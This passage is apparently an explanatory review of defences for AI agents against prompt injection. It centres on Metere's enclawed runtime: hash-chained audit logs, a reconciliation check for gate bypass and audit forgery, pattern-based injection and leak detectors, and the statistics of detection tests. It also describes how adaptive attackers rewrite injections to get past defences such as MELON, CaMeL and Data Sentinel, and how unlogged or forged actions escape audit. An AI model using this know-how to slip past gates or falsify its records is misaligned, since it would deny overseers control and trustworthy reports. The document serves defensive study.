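The hash chain depends on SHA-256, and the module signatures depend on Ed25519. If an attacker could find a different log entry with the same SHA-256 hash, they could swap the entries without breaking the chain. If they could forge Ed25519 signatures, they could approve a malicious module without stealing a key or touching the trust root. Forged signatures would also undermine the commercial version's witness records.

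Metere's outside control is cryptographic software validated under FIPS 140-3, a US government standard. *enclawed* can require the FIPS-approved mode at startup but does not by default, and the operator has to supply the validated software. Validation tests whether software implements approved algorithms correctly, but someone could still find a weakness in the algorithms themselves.

That risk has become more concrete since Metere's papers appeared in May. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not name the algorithms. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers.

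Ed25519 may be among the affected algorithms because it uses elliptic curves. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who received a briefing and advises people to assume that the problem covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves. SHA-256 uses neither, so this advice gives no reason to doubt the hash chain.

A designer can no longer assume the module signatures are safe, even though nobody has publicly shown how to forge one. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the ability to change algorithms as the real measure of readiness. For *enclawed*, changing algorithms would mean re-signing every approved module with a post-quantum algorithm and then removing the old keys from the trust root. As long as the runtime still accepts Ed25519 signatures, an attacker who learned to forge them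 could load their own module.

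## How does a runtime detect the failures it already knows?

If nobody can tamper with the audit log or the code that writes it, the log can serve as evidence. After the agent acts, Metere's runtime compares the log with what actually changed, which can reveal an unrecorded payment however the attacker caused it. The runtime also has content gates that search messages before they go out, but these find only the patterns on their list, such as the format of a card number.

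### The reconciliation check

Metere calls the comparison a biconditional check because it works in both directions. Every real change should have a matching log entry, and every logged success should have a matching change. Accountants reconcile a cash book with a bank statement in the same way, so "reconciliation check" is a plainer name for it.

The check reduces each action to a (capability, target) pair. The capability is the type of action, such as making a payment or sending a message. The target is what the action affects, such as an account, a recipient or a file. For each pair, $D$ counts the real changes and $S$ counts the successful actions in the audit log. When the email assistant pays the plumber and messages the flatmate, $D$ and $S$ should both contain (pay, plumber) once and (message, flatmate) once. Repeats count, so if the bank pays the plumber twice and the log contains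 one payment, $D$ and $S$ differ.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* describes a log that records the request, the decision and the outcome for each irreversible action, all with the same request number. $S$ includes only the outcomes marked as successful, so a payment that the gate refused stays in the log for later investigators but is not in $S$.

The check then gives one of four results:

$$
\text{CHECK}(D,S)=
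\begin{cases}
\text{OK} & \text{if } D=S\\
\text{F1, gate bypass} & \text{if } D\supsetneq S\\
\text{F2, audit forgery} & \text{if } S\supsetneq D\\
\text{F4, wrong target} & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

The expression $D \supsetneq S$ means that $D$ contains everything in $S$ and at least one more thing. F3, silent failure, has no separate line because it looks like one of the others.

### The four failure modes

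Suppose the gate has approved two actions, paying the plumber and messaging the flatmate.

| Case | Real changes ($D$) | Logged successes ($S$) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | Pay plumber, message flatmate | Pay plumber, message flatmate | OK |
| F1, gate bypass | Pay plumber, message flatmate, pay stranger | Pay plumber, message flatmate | F1 |
| F2, audit forgery | Message flatmate | Pay plumber, message flatmate | F2 |
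| F3, silent failure | Pay plumber, message flatmate | Message flatmate | F1 |
| F4, wrong target | Pay stranger, message flatmate | Pay plumber, message flatmate | F4 |

In the F1 case, a payment to a stranger bypassed the gate and left no log entry. In the F2 case, the log contains a payment that never took place. In the F4 case, the gate approved a payment to the plumber but the money went to the stranger, so the log and the actual payments each include one that the other lacks.

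In the F3 row, a payment failed partway. The money left the account, but the connection to the bank dropped and the runtime logged a failure. The payment is therefore in $D$ but not in $S$, and the check reports F1. If the payment had failed completely and the runtime had logged that, $D$ and $S$ would match, as they should.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* defines F3 the other way round, as an action that silently fails while the runtime logs a success. The payment is then in $S$ but not in $D$, which looks like F2. An attacker who could fake the bank's confirmation could cause this without altering the log, because the runtime would record the false success itself.

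The result is therefore only a clue to the cause. Two unrelated faults can even look like a third. For example, the check reports F4 if a payment to the stranger bypassed the gate and the message to the flatmate was logged as sent but never arrived. The check also lists the mismatched pairs, so a person can work out what happened.

All of this happens after the action. The runtime in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* can repeat the check between rounds of an agent's work and end the session if it finds a mismatch. That might prevent a second payment to the stranger, but it would not recover the first 240 euros.

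### What the key leaves out

The check matches changes to log entries by capability and target, and ignores the content of the action. Suppose an injected email makes the assistant ask the flatmate to send half the plumber's bill to a stranger's account. The gate approves a message to the flatmate, the flatmate receives one, and the log records it. $D$ equals $S$, even though the message is false.

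*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* calls this F5, wrong content on the correct target, and lists it among the failures the check does not catch. The key also omits the payment amount. If the gate approves 240 euros for the plumber and the bank sends 2,400, the check still finds one payment to the plumber on each side. Errors can also cancel out. If the user approves 240 euros for the plumber and 60 for an electrician, and a bug swaps the two amounts, $D$ and $S$ still match.

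The key also omits order and timing. The assistant could tell the flatmate that the bill is settled before paying it, or pay it a week late, and the check would still pass as long as both actions fell within the period it compares. An action that only reads data makes no change, so it does not appear in $D$.

A more detailed key would catch some of these errors. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which a person approves an email to a named recipient with a particular attachment. The approval identifies the attachment by its hash. The mail gateway, the server that all outgoing email must pass through, computes the hash of the attachment it delivers. If someone has swapped the file since the approval, the hashes differ. OpenClaw's command approvals, which are off by default, work similarly. Each covers one exact command and the contents of the files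 it uses, and the runtime refuses to run the command if either has changed.

Adding the amount to the key for payments would expose the 2,400 euros in the same way. It would not help with the message to the flatmate, because the false request was already in the text the gate approved, so the approved and delivered content would be identical.

### Where the two records come from

The check is reliable only if both its inputs are. $S$ comes from the audit log, whose hash chain exposes simple edits but not entries missing from the end. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a safety layer for AI agents that design genomes, points out that any opening stretch of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a log that has lost its last ten entries looks like a valid, shorter log. An auditor can detect the loss by keeping the latest hash and entry count elsewhere. The reconciliation check could also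 detect it if the missing entries included a successful payment, because the bank would still have a record of it.

A chain also doesn't show that the runtime recorded every event. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) presents a tamper-evident log for agents but explicitly rules out completeness as a goal, so the system protects only the events that reach it.

Log entries can go missing without any attack. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a test log lost 9.66 per cent of its records when two processes wrote to it at once and 31.32 per cent when eight did. At the lower rate, about ten of every 100 genuine payments an assistant made would have no log entry, and the check would report a gate bypass. *enclawed* avoids this within a single logger by queuing simultaneous entries.

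$D$ is harder to obtain. For files, a program can find changes by comparing each file's hash from before and after the agent runs. For payments and messages, the bank and the mail server hold the evidence. If $D$ came from the runtime's own notes instead, a payment the runtime missed could be absent from both records, and $D$ would equal $S$.

Zhao proves a general version of this point. Suppose a company claims that a person approved everything its agent did, and an auditor has only the company's records. If the company left out an unapproved action, the records would look the same as if the action had never happened. The auditor therefore cannot confirm the claim, however well signatures and hash chains protect the records. The auditor needs evidence from someone else that would show any missing action.

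Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches in *Hearsay*. They added a hash chain to the records of aider, a coding agent, and made it write a false record in each of 28 runs. Half of these records omitted one of the model's replies, and half added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified all 28. The researchers also kept a separate ledger of what passed between the runtime and the model, and compared it with the runtime's records in both directions. In one set of runs, with rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 altered records and raised no alarm on 84 unaltered ones.

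The outside ledger also exposed a fault in SWE-agent, another coding agent, that nobody had planted. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent's records left out replies it had refused to process and did not show that anything was missing. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the runtime.

An independent record still needs interpretation. In one of Zhao's examples, the agent's log contains three emails but the mail gateway's log contains four. The agent may have sent the fourth through an unlogged path, its log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao leaves the case undecided until another record shows who sent the email. Metere's formula would report F1. It would also report F1 if the user of the email assistant paid a bill by hand from the shared bank account, unless someone first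 removed that payment from $D$.

OpenClaw added an audit ledger after Metere's paper appeared in May. According to OpenClaw's *Audit history*, the ledger records agent runs and tool actions by default, and messages if the operator turns that on, but it does not store the arguments of tool calls. For the plumber's bill, it could show that the payment tool ran but not which account received the money, so it could not supply the pair that the check needs. OpenClaw also warns that a missing entry does not prove that nothing happened, because the ledger can drop records when its queue is full or the program crashes.

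### Content gates

*enclawed* has two content gates. An injection detector looks for phrases in capital letters that tell a model to disregard its instructions, and for imitations of the markers that separate speakers in the model's input. A leak scanner looks for confidentiality markings, access keys for online services, and personal data such as card and phone numbers. It rates each match's severity from low to critical.

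These gates can act before harm occurs. If the assistant tried to send the flatmate a message containing the user's card number, a match could block the message. The gates are also fast and always return the same result for the same text. Metere deliberately keeps them simple and leaves deeper analysis to dedicated tools that an operator can add.

### Metere's experiment

Metere compared three runtimes: OpenClaw, the open-source version of *enclawed*, and a commercial version with extra monitoring. Each received the same chat messages, addressed to Discord or Telegram. The main run used 100 attacks and 100 legitimate messages for each failure mode and channel, for a total of 1,600 samples. A program generated the messages from templates, and the attack templates used patterns that the gates were built to find.

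Two more runs followed, one with 80,000 template samples on Telegram alone and one in which ten language models wrote up to 1,600 samples each. Some models refused to write attacks and others hit usage limits, so only four to six produced at least ten usable attacks for any given failure mode.

| Run | Samples | OpenClaw's detection rate | Hardened versions' detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates, two channels | 1,600 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
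| Templates, Telegram only | 80,000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Ten models, two channels | Up to 1,600 per model | 0.000 | 1.000 of the attacks counted |

In the main run, neither hardened version blocked a legitimate message. In the 80,000-sample run, the commercial version with all its monitoring switched on blocked 37,787 of the 40,000 legitimate messages, or 94 per cent. Its monitor treats more than about 60 requests a minute as suspicious, and the test sent them far faster. Metere considers this the correct response to abnormal traffic and reports results for the content gates separately, without the monitor. That is reasonable, but the full system's perfect detection rate in this run means little because it blocked nearly everything.

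OpenClaw scored zeros because the test checked only whether its message-sending code would reject certain text, and that code had no filter. The test program called the send command directly, in a dry-run mode that stops before anything reaches the network. It left out the agent loop, so no model read the messages or decided what to do with them. Metere describes OpenClaw as a negative control, a comparison case that lets everything through. OpenClaw's developers rely on tool policies and an optional sandbox to contain a misled model, and the test exercised neither.

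The reported times make it unclear how much of the main run used live chat channels. Metere reports that the whole run took 42 seconds, but also describes a pause of at least 600 milliseconds between posts. At that pace, 1,600 posts would take at least 16 minutes. The test program has a setting that turns off posting but keeps the gates working, which may explain the difference.

Metere also has a commercial interest in the result. Metere argues that OpenClaw is obsolete, and the author's firm, Metere Consulting, sells the proprietary version of *enclawed*. Other researchers can repeat the comparison for the open-source version, because its code and the test program are public, but they cannot inspect the commercial version's design.

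### How the tests differ from the definitions

F1 to F4 are mismatches between the log and the world. For three of them, the experiment tested something else.

| Failure mode | Definition | What the test used | What caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | A change has no successful log entry | Chat text with signs of prompt injection | Injection detector |
| F2 | A logged success has no matching change | Harmless text and a false log entry | Reconciliation check |
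| F3 | An action partly succeeds, but the log shows a failure | Chat text containing something shaped like an access key or card number | Leak scanner |
| F4 | An approved action reaches a different target | Chat text containing an email address and a phone number | Leak scanner |

Of the 800 attacks in the main run, 600 were text for the content gates to recognise, and only the 200 F2 samples tested the reconciliation check. Prompt injection could start a gate bypass, so the F1 test is somewhat related to F1's definition. But blocking a suspicious message does not show that the runtime would notice a payment that had already bypassed the gate.

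The F4 test matches its definition less closely. A message can go to the wrong person without containing any contact details, and many correctly addressed messages do contain them. The same rule would presumably block the assistant from sending a plumber the user's phone number and email address to arrange a visit. Metere reports no false alarms in the main run, but that result depends on what the legitimate templates contained.

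The F2 test did use the check as defined, though in a very simple setting. For each sample, the test program wrote a log entry for an action that had not happened and added nothing to $D$. It gave the entry a unique label, so the check compared only that one item. The check did not have to reconcile a long log or obtain $D$ from a bank. OpenClaw appears to have received only the harmless text that came with each sample. It accepted this text for delivery, as any user would want, and the test counted each delivery as a missed attack because OpenClaw had no way to detect the false entry.

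*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* reports a separate simulation that comes closer to the definitions. Groups of two to eight agents worked on collections of 10 to 200 files, and the gate approved every irreversible request. In 21,600 runs, the test program introduced a real mismatch halfway through: a write that bypassed the gate, a false log entry, an approved action that did nothing, or an action on the wrong file. The check caught the mismatch in all of these runs and raised no alarm in 5,400 runs without one.

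This is better evidence that the check can detect all four mismatches when both records are complete. The large number of runs adds less than it might seem to, because the check always gives the same answer for the same $D$ and $S$. $D$ was also easy to obtain in the simulation, since the program could recompute the hash of every file at the end of each run. The email assistant would instead have to wait for the bank's record of the plumber's payment.

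## What does a 100 per cent detection rate show?

Metere's hardened runtimes caught every attack that counted in all three runs. A perfect score can be partly luck, especially in a small test. If the email assistant's gate normally catches 80 per cent of hostile emails, it will catch ten out of ten in about one test in nine, so a perfect score on ten emails doesn't rule out a gate that misses a fifth of attacks.

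### Sampling error

A confidence interval puts a number on this uncertainty. Metere uses the Wilson score interval. If a gate catches $k$ of $n$ attacks, the two ends of the interval are

$$\frac{k+z^2/2}{n+z^2}\;\pm\;\frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4}},$$

where $z$ sets the level of confidence and is 1.96 for 95 per cent. If testers repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95 per cent of their intervals would contain the gate's true detection rate.

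For a perfect score, $k$ equals $n$ and the first term under the square root is zero. The upper end is then 1 and the lower end is $n/(n+z^2)$, or about $n/(n+3.84)$.

| Attacks caught | Calculation | Lower end of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 3 / 6.84 | 0.44 |
| 10 of 10 | 10 / 13.84 | 0.72 |
| 200 of 200 | 200 / 203.84 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 of 10,000 | 10,000 / 10,003.84 | 0.9996 |

The first row comes from an actual run with model-written attacks. In 200 attempts at one failure mode, Llama 3.1 70B produced only three samples that counted. The gate caught all three, so its recall was 1.000, but a gate that misses half of such attacks could also have caught all three by chance. Metere reports the interval and warns against ranking this result with those from larger samples.

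The same calculation applies to false alarms. If a gate blocks none of $n$ ordinary messages, the upper end of the interval for its false-positive rate is $z^2/(n+z^2)$. For 0 of 100, that is 3.84 / 103.84, or about 0.037 (Metere gives 0.036). If the email assistant's user receives 1,000 ordinary emails a month, a test in which the gate blocks none of 100 messages is compatible with it blocking up to 37 of the user's emails each month.

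Many tests have too little data to compare two defences. In Shaw's test of a frontier model, 1 of 43 attacks succeeded with no defence and none succeeded with the best of three defences. The confidence intervals for these success rates are 0.4 to 12.1 per cent and 0 to 8.2 per cent, so the test can't show that the defence helped. Shaw calculated that reliably detecting even a fall in the success rate from 60 to 35 per cent would take 62 attacks per defence.

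The formula also treats every attack as an independent random draw, but test samples are often near-copies of each other. Metere's largest run had 10,000 attacks for each failure mode, all generated from templates. A scanner that recognises one format of card number will still recognise it when the digits change, so most of those samples repeat an earlier test.

Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) faced the same problem in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, which tests an assistant for the control room of the Greek electricity grid. Code around the model enforces four rules, including one that requires an operator's approval for any action with side effects. The researchers ran 118 tasks five times each, and the rules held in all 590 runs. For a perfect score they report $0.05^{1/n}$, the lowest true rate at which $n$ clean runs in a row would have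 at least a 5 per cent chance of happening. With $n = 590$ this gives 99.49 per cent. If repeating a task adds no information, $n$ is 118 and the bound drops to 97.5 per cent. Mylonas and colleagues acknowledge that the runs are not independent and that the bounds describe only their fixed benchmark.

### Which attacks were counted

A detection rate also depends on its denominator, the number of attacks the tester counted. That number was hard to establish in Metere's model-written run because a model's polite refusal contains no attack, so a gate that lets the refusal through has not missed an attack.

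Metere therefore counted a sample as an attack if the gate had blocked it or if a separate set of patterns, applied afterwards, recognised it. This rule includes every attack the gate blocked but leaves out any attack that both the gate and the later patterns missed.

For the failure mode that tests the leak scanner, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 200 messages that were supposed to contain something like an access key. Only 76 counted towards recall, and the gate had blocked all of them, so its recall was 1.000. The other 124 included refusals, but also some attempted leaks in forms that no pattern matched.

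Metere then added five patterns to the scanner, corrected a sixth, and repeated the test with four models.

| Model | Caught per 100, before | Caught per 100, after | Recall, both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 61 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B | 55 | 60 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82 | 84 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82.5 | 90 | 1.000 |
| Total | 257.5 | 295 | 1.000 |

The scanner caught 23 more of Llama's messages per 100 than before, but its recall did not change. If Llama's messages contained 61 leaks per 100 all along, the old scanner caught 38 of the 61, or about 62 per cent.

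That figure is only an illustration, because the models wrote new messages for the second run. The "before" column also comes from two chat channels, with the counts halved, and the "after" column from one. Chance is unlikely to explain the rise for Llama, but ordinary variation between samples could explain the rise for each of the other three models. Running the old and new scanners on the same messages would settle the matter, and it would need little computing time because the gates take microseconds per message.

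The new scanner's recall is also uncertain. It caught 61 of Llama's 100 messages, and nobody has established how many of the other 39 were refusals and how many were leaks in yet another form.

Metere's claim that the denominator stayed the same when the scanner changed conflicts with the paper's own description of the new patterns. Metere argues that the later patterns were fixed before the change and cover everything that either version of the scanner can match. But according to the description, the newly caught messages had previously matched neither the scanner nor the later patterns, and they entered the denominator because the new scanner blocked them.

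The first run's perfect score supports the same conclusion. If the later patterns had covered the new forms, any such message in the first run would have counted as a miss, and recall would have been below 1. So either the first run contained no such messages, in which case the new patterns don't explain the rise, or the later patterns failed to recognise them. The denominator also differs between two of Metere's tables, which count 119 and 165 of Gemma's original 200 messages as attacks.

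Metere describes the gain as wider coverage and denies that the old scanner missed anything. This is partly reasonable, because some of the new patterns match placeholders too short to be working keys, and letting one through may do no harm. But blocking harmless messages adds little protection, so the 14.6 per cent increase in catches is a substantial improvement only if the extra messages were harmful, and in that case the old scanner did miss them.

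A tester can avoid the problem by deciding what counts as an attack before the gate processes it. Metere suggests replacing the later patterns with an independent secret scanner, like those developers use to find keys in source code, and expects the results to change little. Such a scanner may miss some of the same things as the gate if it also relies on patterns. For the email assistant, a tester could plant a known card number in the user's files and check whether it appears in any form in outgoing messages.

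### Average and worst case

Even if the count is sound, the Wilson interval applies only to attacks drawn at random from the same source as the test, and an attacker can choose which attacks to use.

Suppose hostile emails to the assistant fall into five classes. The gate catches every email in four of them and none in the fifth, whose emails read like routine company notices. If class $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of the attacks and the gate catches a fraction $d_i$ of that class, the overall detection rate is $\sum_i w_i d_i$. The same gate can therefore have three very different scores, depending on the shares $w_i$.

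| Attacks sent | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Only the four classes that the gate catches | 100% |
| A mixture in which the fifth class is a tenth | 90% |
| Only the fifth class | 0% |

A company that receives thousands of indiscriminate attacks can use the average to estimate how many will get through, as long as the mix of attacks stays the same. If an attacker is after one particular user's money, the relevant figure is the lowest $d_i$, which is zero here. The attacker doesn't need to know in advance which class works, because they can send one email of each of the five classes. They could also study the gate and write a new attack for it.

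A larger sample does not help if it leaves out the fifth class. The interval's lower bound rises from 0.98 when all 200 attacks from the first four classes are caught to 0.9996 when all 10,000 are caught, but attacks in the fifth class still get through every time.

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the result can shift. The experiment used 40 cases from AgentDojo, a common benchmark of injection attacks on tool-using agents. All 40 attacks failed, even with no defence beyond the model itself, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. The Wilson interval for the attack success rate, 0 of 40, extends to 8.8 per cent.

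The researchers then had a language model rewrite each case so that the planted instruction applied only under a stated condition, concerned the same topic as the user's request, and changed the content of an action without changing which tools the agent used. The undefended model failed on 17.5 per cent of these variants, twice the upper end of the interval.

Defences with perfect scores on the original cases also let some of the variants through:

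- MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for tool calls that appear anyway. The attack success rate was 20 per cent, one case more than with no defence.
- PromptArmor, which screens incoming text, had a rate of 7.5 per cent.
- CaMeL has one model plan the work from the user's request alone, while a second model, which cannot call tools, reads the outside content. It had the lowest rate, 2.5 per cent, but completed only 27.5 per cent of the users' tasks.

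Chang and colleagues chose GPT-5.6-Luna partly because it had resisted all the original attacks, which partly explains the contrast. With 40 cases, the differences between the defences are also uncertain. But changing the mixture of attacks was enough to end every perfect score, even though the variants were not written to beat any particular defence.

Chang and colleagues examined nine existing benchmarks and found that size was a poor guide to variety. LLMail-Inject has 208,095 distinct attack samples but only four scenarios. The researchers described attacks by nine yes-or-no properties, such as whether the text is hidden from the user or whether it tries to change the agent's memory. Any two properties can combine in four ways, which makes 144 combinations across all the pairs. The nine benchmarks together left 19 of these untested, including 15 of the 36 made up only of the less common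 properties.

The researchers ask anyone who publishes a defence to list the kinds of attack it was tested on and the combinations left out. For the email assistant, a separate detection rate for each of the five classes would have shown the zero. Such a list still can't include a class nobody has thought of.

A perfect score can also mean that the test was easy. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tried a simple filter in *Indirect Prompt Injections*. The filter is a language model that reads each tool result together with the user's request and removes anything suspicious. With GPT-4o as the agent, it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 57.7 per cent to zero. The researchers concluded that AgentDojo and similar benchmarks have weak attacks, programming errors and flawed scoring, and called for harder tests.

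Later results support them. PromptArmor's published attack success rate on AgentDojo was 0.47 per cent. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) turned three benchmarks of ordinary agent tasks into tests of prompt injection, and attacks on these tests succeeded against PromptArmor between 35 and 44 per cent of the time. *MetaPI* also used different models and refined each attack over several rounds, so the change of tasks accounts for only part of the gap.

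### When the test itself fails

All of this assumes that the test worked as intended. A test can easily fail without anyone noticing. Shaw's audit found that 39 of 43 attack texts never reached the agent. The test program decided where to plant each text by reading a description of the data source, but it recognised only four exact descriptions. For any other wording, it planted nothing, gave no error message, and carried on with whatever was already in the test environment.

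An undelivered attack can't succeed, so counting it usually makes a defence look better. Suppose a tester sends the email assistant 43 attacks, 39 never arrive, and the other four all lead to a payment. The attack success rate is 4 in 43, or 9 per cent, although every attack that arrived succeeded.

In the audited benchmark, the errors made the agents look more vulnerable than they were. The default environment contained a crude attack of its own, which the program in effect repeated dozens of times, and the scoring counted legitimate uses of a tool as successful attacks. Llama 3.1 8B had a reported attack success rate of 62.8 per cent, but the rate was zero in Shaw's corrected test. According to Bhagwatkar and colleagues, Agent Security Bench has a similar scoring fault because it counts any use of certain tools as a successful attack, even when the tool does something harmless.

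The audited program also measured false alarms incorrectly. It gave every scenario the same few emails, files and database table, so many ordinary tasks failed because a file did not exist, and it counted these failures as false alarms by the defence. The error was evident because the program also reported a high false-alarm rate for the agent with no defence, which cannot raise false alarms. Another model, Gemma 4 12B, had a reputation for being unable to use tools, but it completed ten out of ten simple tool tasks in Shaw's test.

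Some models really can't use tools. Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B failed all ten of the simple tasks, so no injection could make it send an email or change a record. Shaw reports its security as unmeasurable. The absence of successful attacks doesn't show that the model would resist an injection if it could use tools.

Shaw's replacement program checks each scenario before it runs. It refuses to start if:

- the place where the attack text should go does not exist;
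- the user's task would never lead the agent to read that place;
- the condition for a successful attack could never be met;
- the user's task can't be completed with the files and tools provided.

These checks would have caught the 39 missing texts, but they can't guarantee that the agent reads the planted text during a particular run, because a defence may lead the agent to take a different route. Wang and colleagues found that this happened often, so they report two rates. The net rate divides the number of successful attacks by the number of all attacks in the test, and the effective rate divides it by the number of attacks the agent came across.

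| Defence and benchmark | Successes, all attacks | Net rate | Successes, attacks reached | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, AppWorld | 24 of 48 | 50.0% | 24 of 41 | 58.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign, AppWorld | 1 of 48 | 2.1% | 1 of 4 | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, AppWorld | 0 of 48 | 0% | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| CaMeL, Terminal-Bench | 0 of 45 | 0% | 0 of 0 | Undefined |

AppWorld tests personal assistants, and Terminal-Bench tests agents that type commands. Meta-SecAlign is a small model trained to resist injections. Its net rate was only 2.1 per cent, but it encountered just four of the 48 attacks, one of which succeeded. The effective rate of one in four has a Wilson interval of about 5 to 70 per cent, so it is very imprecise.

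CaMeL got a perfect score on Terminal-Bench without reaching any attacks, and it scored zero on the ordinary tasks there. On AppWorld it reached 20 attacks and had no failures, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 16 per cent. The model may not have received all 20, because, as Wang and colleagues explain, their version of CaMeL sometimes used an original copy of a tool's result instead of the altered one.

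A defence that keeps the agent away from a hostile page makes the user safer, which is a reason to use the net rate. But the researchers placed each attack where an undefended agent would find it. An attacker who knew which pages the defended agent reads could put the attack there instead.

The control-room study confirms during the run that the attack was delivered. For attacks that need planted text or corrupted data, the test program installs the material beforehand and removes it afterwards. It scores the run only if the run's records show that the material took effect. For planted text, it also records that the text reached the model. Mylonas and colleagues report that every such attack was active. They take their results from the audit log, cross-checked against the response trace, not from the model's account of what it did.

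They also checked that the test could fail. With the approval gate switched off, all 45 requests that needed an operator's approval went ahead without it. With the list of permitted tools switched off, all nine attempts to use a forbidden tool got past the point where the layer normally stops them. These trials show that the model did attempt forbidden actions, so the perfect scores with the controls switched on were due to the controls.

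Metere's template test meets this standard reasonably well. The samples went straight to the gates, so no agent could take a different route, and the records show which detector caused each block. Metere did not switch off the detectors one at a time, and lists that as future work.

Confirming that an attack was delivered does not widen the range of attacks tested. Only one of the 118 control-room tasks planted instructions in a tool's output, which is how a stranger's email reaches the email assistant. That task ran five times in the main experiment, so the 590 clean runs include five tests of indirect injection, all with the same attack.

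## What happens when the attacker knows the defence or tries something new?

The control-room researchers chose their one injection before the test began, and Metere's templates were also fixed in advance. An attacker targeting the email assistant could read the gate's code first, then see what happened to one email and change the next.

### What "white-box" can mean

Metere defines a white-box attacker as one who has read the runtime's source code and rules. This attacker knows which card number formats the leak scanner recognises, but may know nothing about the language model, which often runs on another company's computers.

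*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) uses "white-box" to mean access to the model itself. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, can observe its internal states and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the probability of a given output. A program can use gradients to improve an attack step by step instead of guessing. The paper also defines two kinds of black-box attacker. One sees the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs, and the other sees only the text it produces.

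*AttriGuard* (He et al.), which presents a defence that checks why an agent requests each tool call, describes a third version of the attacker. This "adaptive" attacker knows the agent, the defence and the user's request, and sees how the defence reacts to each attempt. Against the email assistant, this attacker would know that the user had just asked to pay the plumber and would see the payment gate refuse a transfer. The paper contrasts this with a "realistic" attacker, who has none of this information and has to write text that might work on many agents and tasks.

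The email assistant's attacker has read the code but can't inspect the model, which is white-box access by Metere's definition and black-box access by Nasr and colleagues' definition. This attacker also gets little feedback, because the only sign that an email has failed is that the money doesn't arrive.

"Adaptive" is ambiguous too. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from *AttriGuard*'s) points out that machine-learning papers often use it for attackers who know the defence, while security researchers use it for attackers who refine their attack over repeated attempts. It calls the first kind "defense-adaptive" and the second "iterative-adaptive", though an attacker could be both.

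### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Designs tend to leak through staff, manuals and stolen equipment, and replacing a design takes far longer than replacing a key. Security engineers now apply his principle to most kinds of system. Nasr and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs when they assume that the attacker knows the system's design.

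The email assistant can still have secrets under this principle, such as the bank account password and the private keys used to approve add-on modules. The operator can change any of them after a leak. The gate's rules don't count as a secret, even if the company has never published them.

A list of forbidden patterns loses much of its value once the attacker has read it, because the attacker can see what it leaves out. The attacker can also run the gate on their own computer, where the operator never sees the failed attempts. The reconciliation check depends less on the attacker's ignorance. An attacker who reads its formula learns that it ignores the amount of a payment, but an unlogged payment still won't match the log.

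MELON runs the agent a second time with a substitute request in place of the user's, and it works best if the attacker doesn't know the substitute. The substitute is part of the design, so under Kerckhoffs's principle a defender should assume that the attacker knows it. Nasr and colleagues' attack on MELON succeeded 76 per cent of the time without knowledge of its design and 95 per cent of the time with it.

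Data Sentinel, another defence in their study, relies on a secret key that the operator can change at any time. It asks a model to repeat the key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the model fails. Nasr and colleagues still got the protected model to do a different task from the one assigned, with over 80 per cent accuracy, about the same as for an undefended model. The example they publish does not mention the key, so keeping the key secret does not protect against it.

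### Assuming an informed attacker and testing one

A threat model can grant the attacker knowledge that nobody uses in the test.

| Work | What the stated attacker knows | Where the tested attacks came from |
|---|---|---|
| Metere | The source code and the gates' rules | Templates based on the gates' own patterns, and ten language models following a written brief |
| *PIPETTE* | The defence's mechanism and the results of earlier attempts | Search programs that used earlier results but had no instructions specific to the defence |
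| *AttriGuard* | The agent, the defence, the user's task and the defence's reactions | A search program that received a description of the defence and a summary of its decisions |

In Metere's main test, the attack templates used patterns from the gates' own source code, which favoured the gates. An attacker who knew the code would avoid those patterns. The ten language models were told what content to write and that it was for security research. Metere does not report giving any of them the source code.

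Metere lists further tests that would satisfy a very demanding reviewer, such as larger samples from language models and several random seeds. The list does not include a test against a white-box attacker, who can read the code, although the paper's threat model describes one. The 100 per cent detection rate is therefore very weak evidence of how well the defence would detect such an attacker.

The gap in *PIPETTE* is smaller. Its attackers made up to 250 attempts at each task and learned from the results, so they were iterative-adaptive. But *PIPETTE* used the search programs' public instructions unchanged, so nobody tried to exploit the specific way its defence works.

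To test Metere's claim directly, one could give skilled people the source code and a fixed budget, and ask them to get a planted card number past the scanner in any form. If they failed, that would be some evidence that the scanner resists white-box attackers. Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers try to break their own defences and make it easy for others to try. They also warn that no such test can prove a defence robust, because a better attacker may come along.

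### What adaptive attackers achieved

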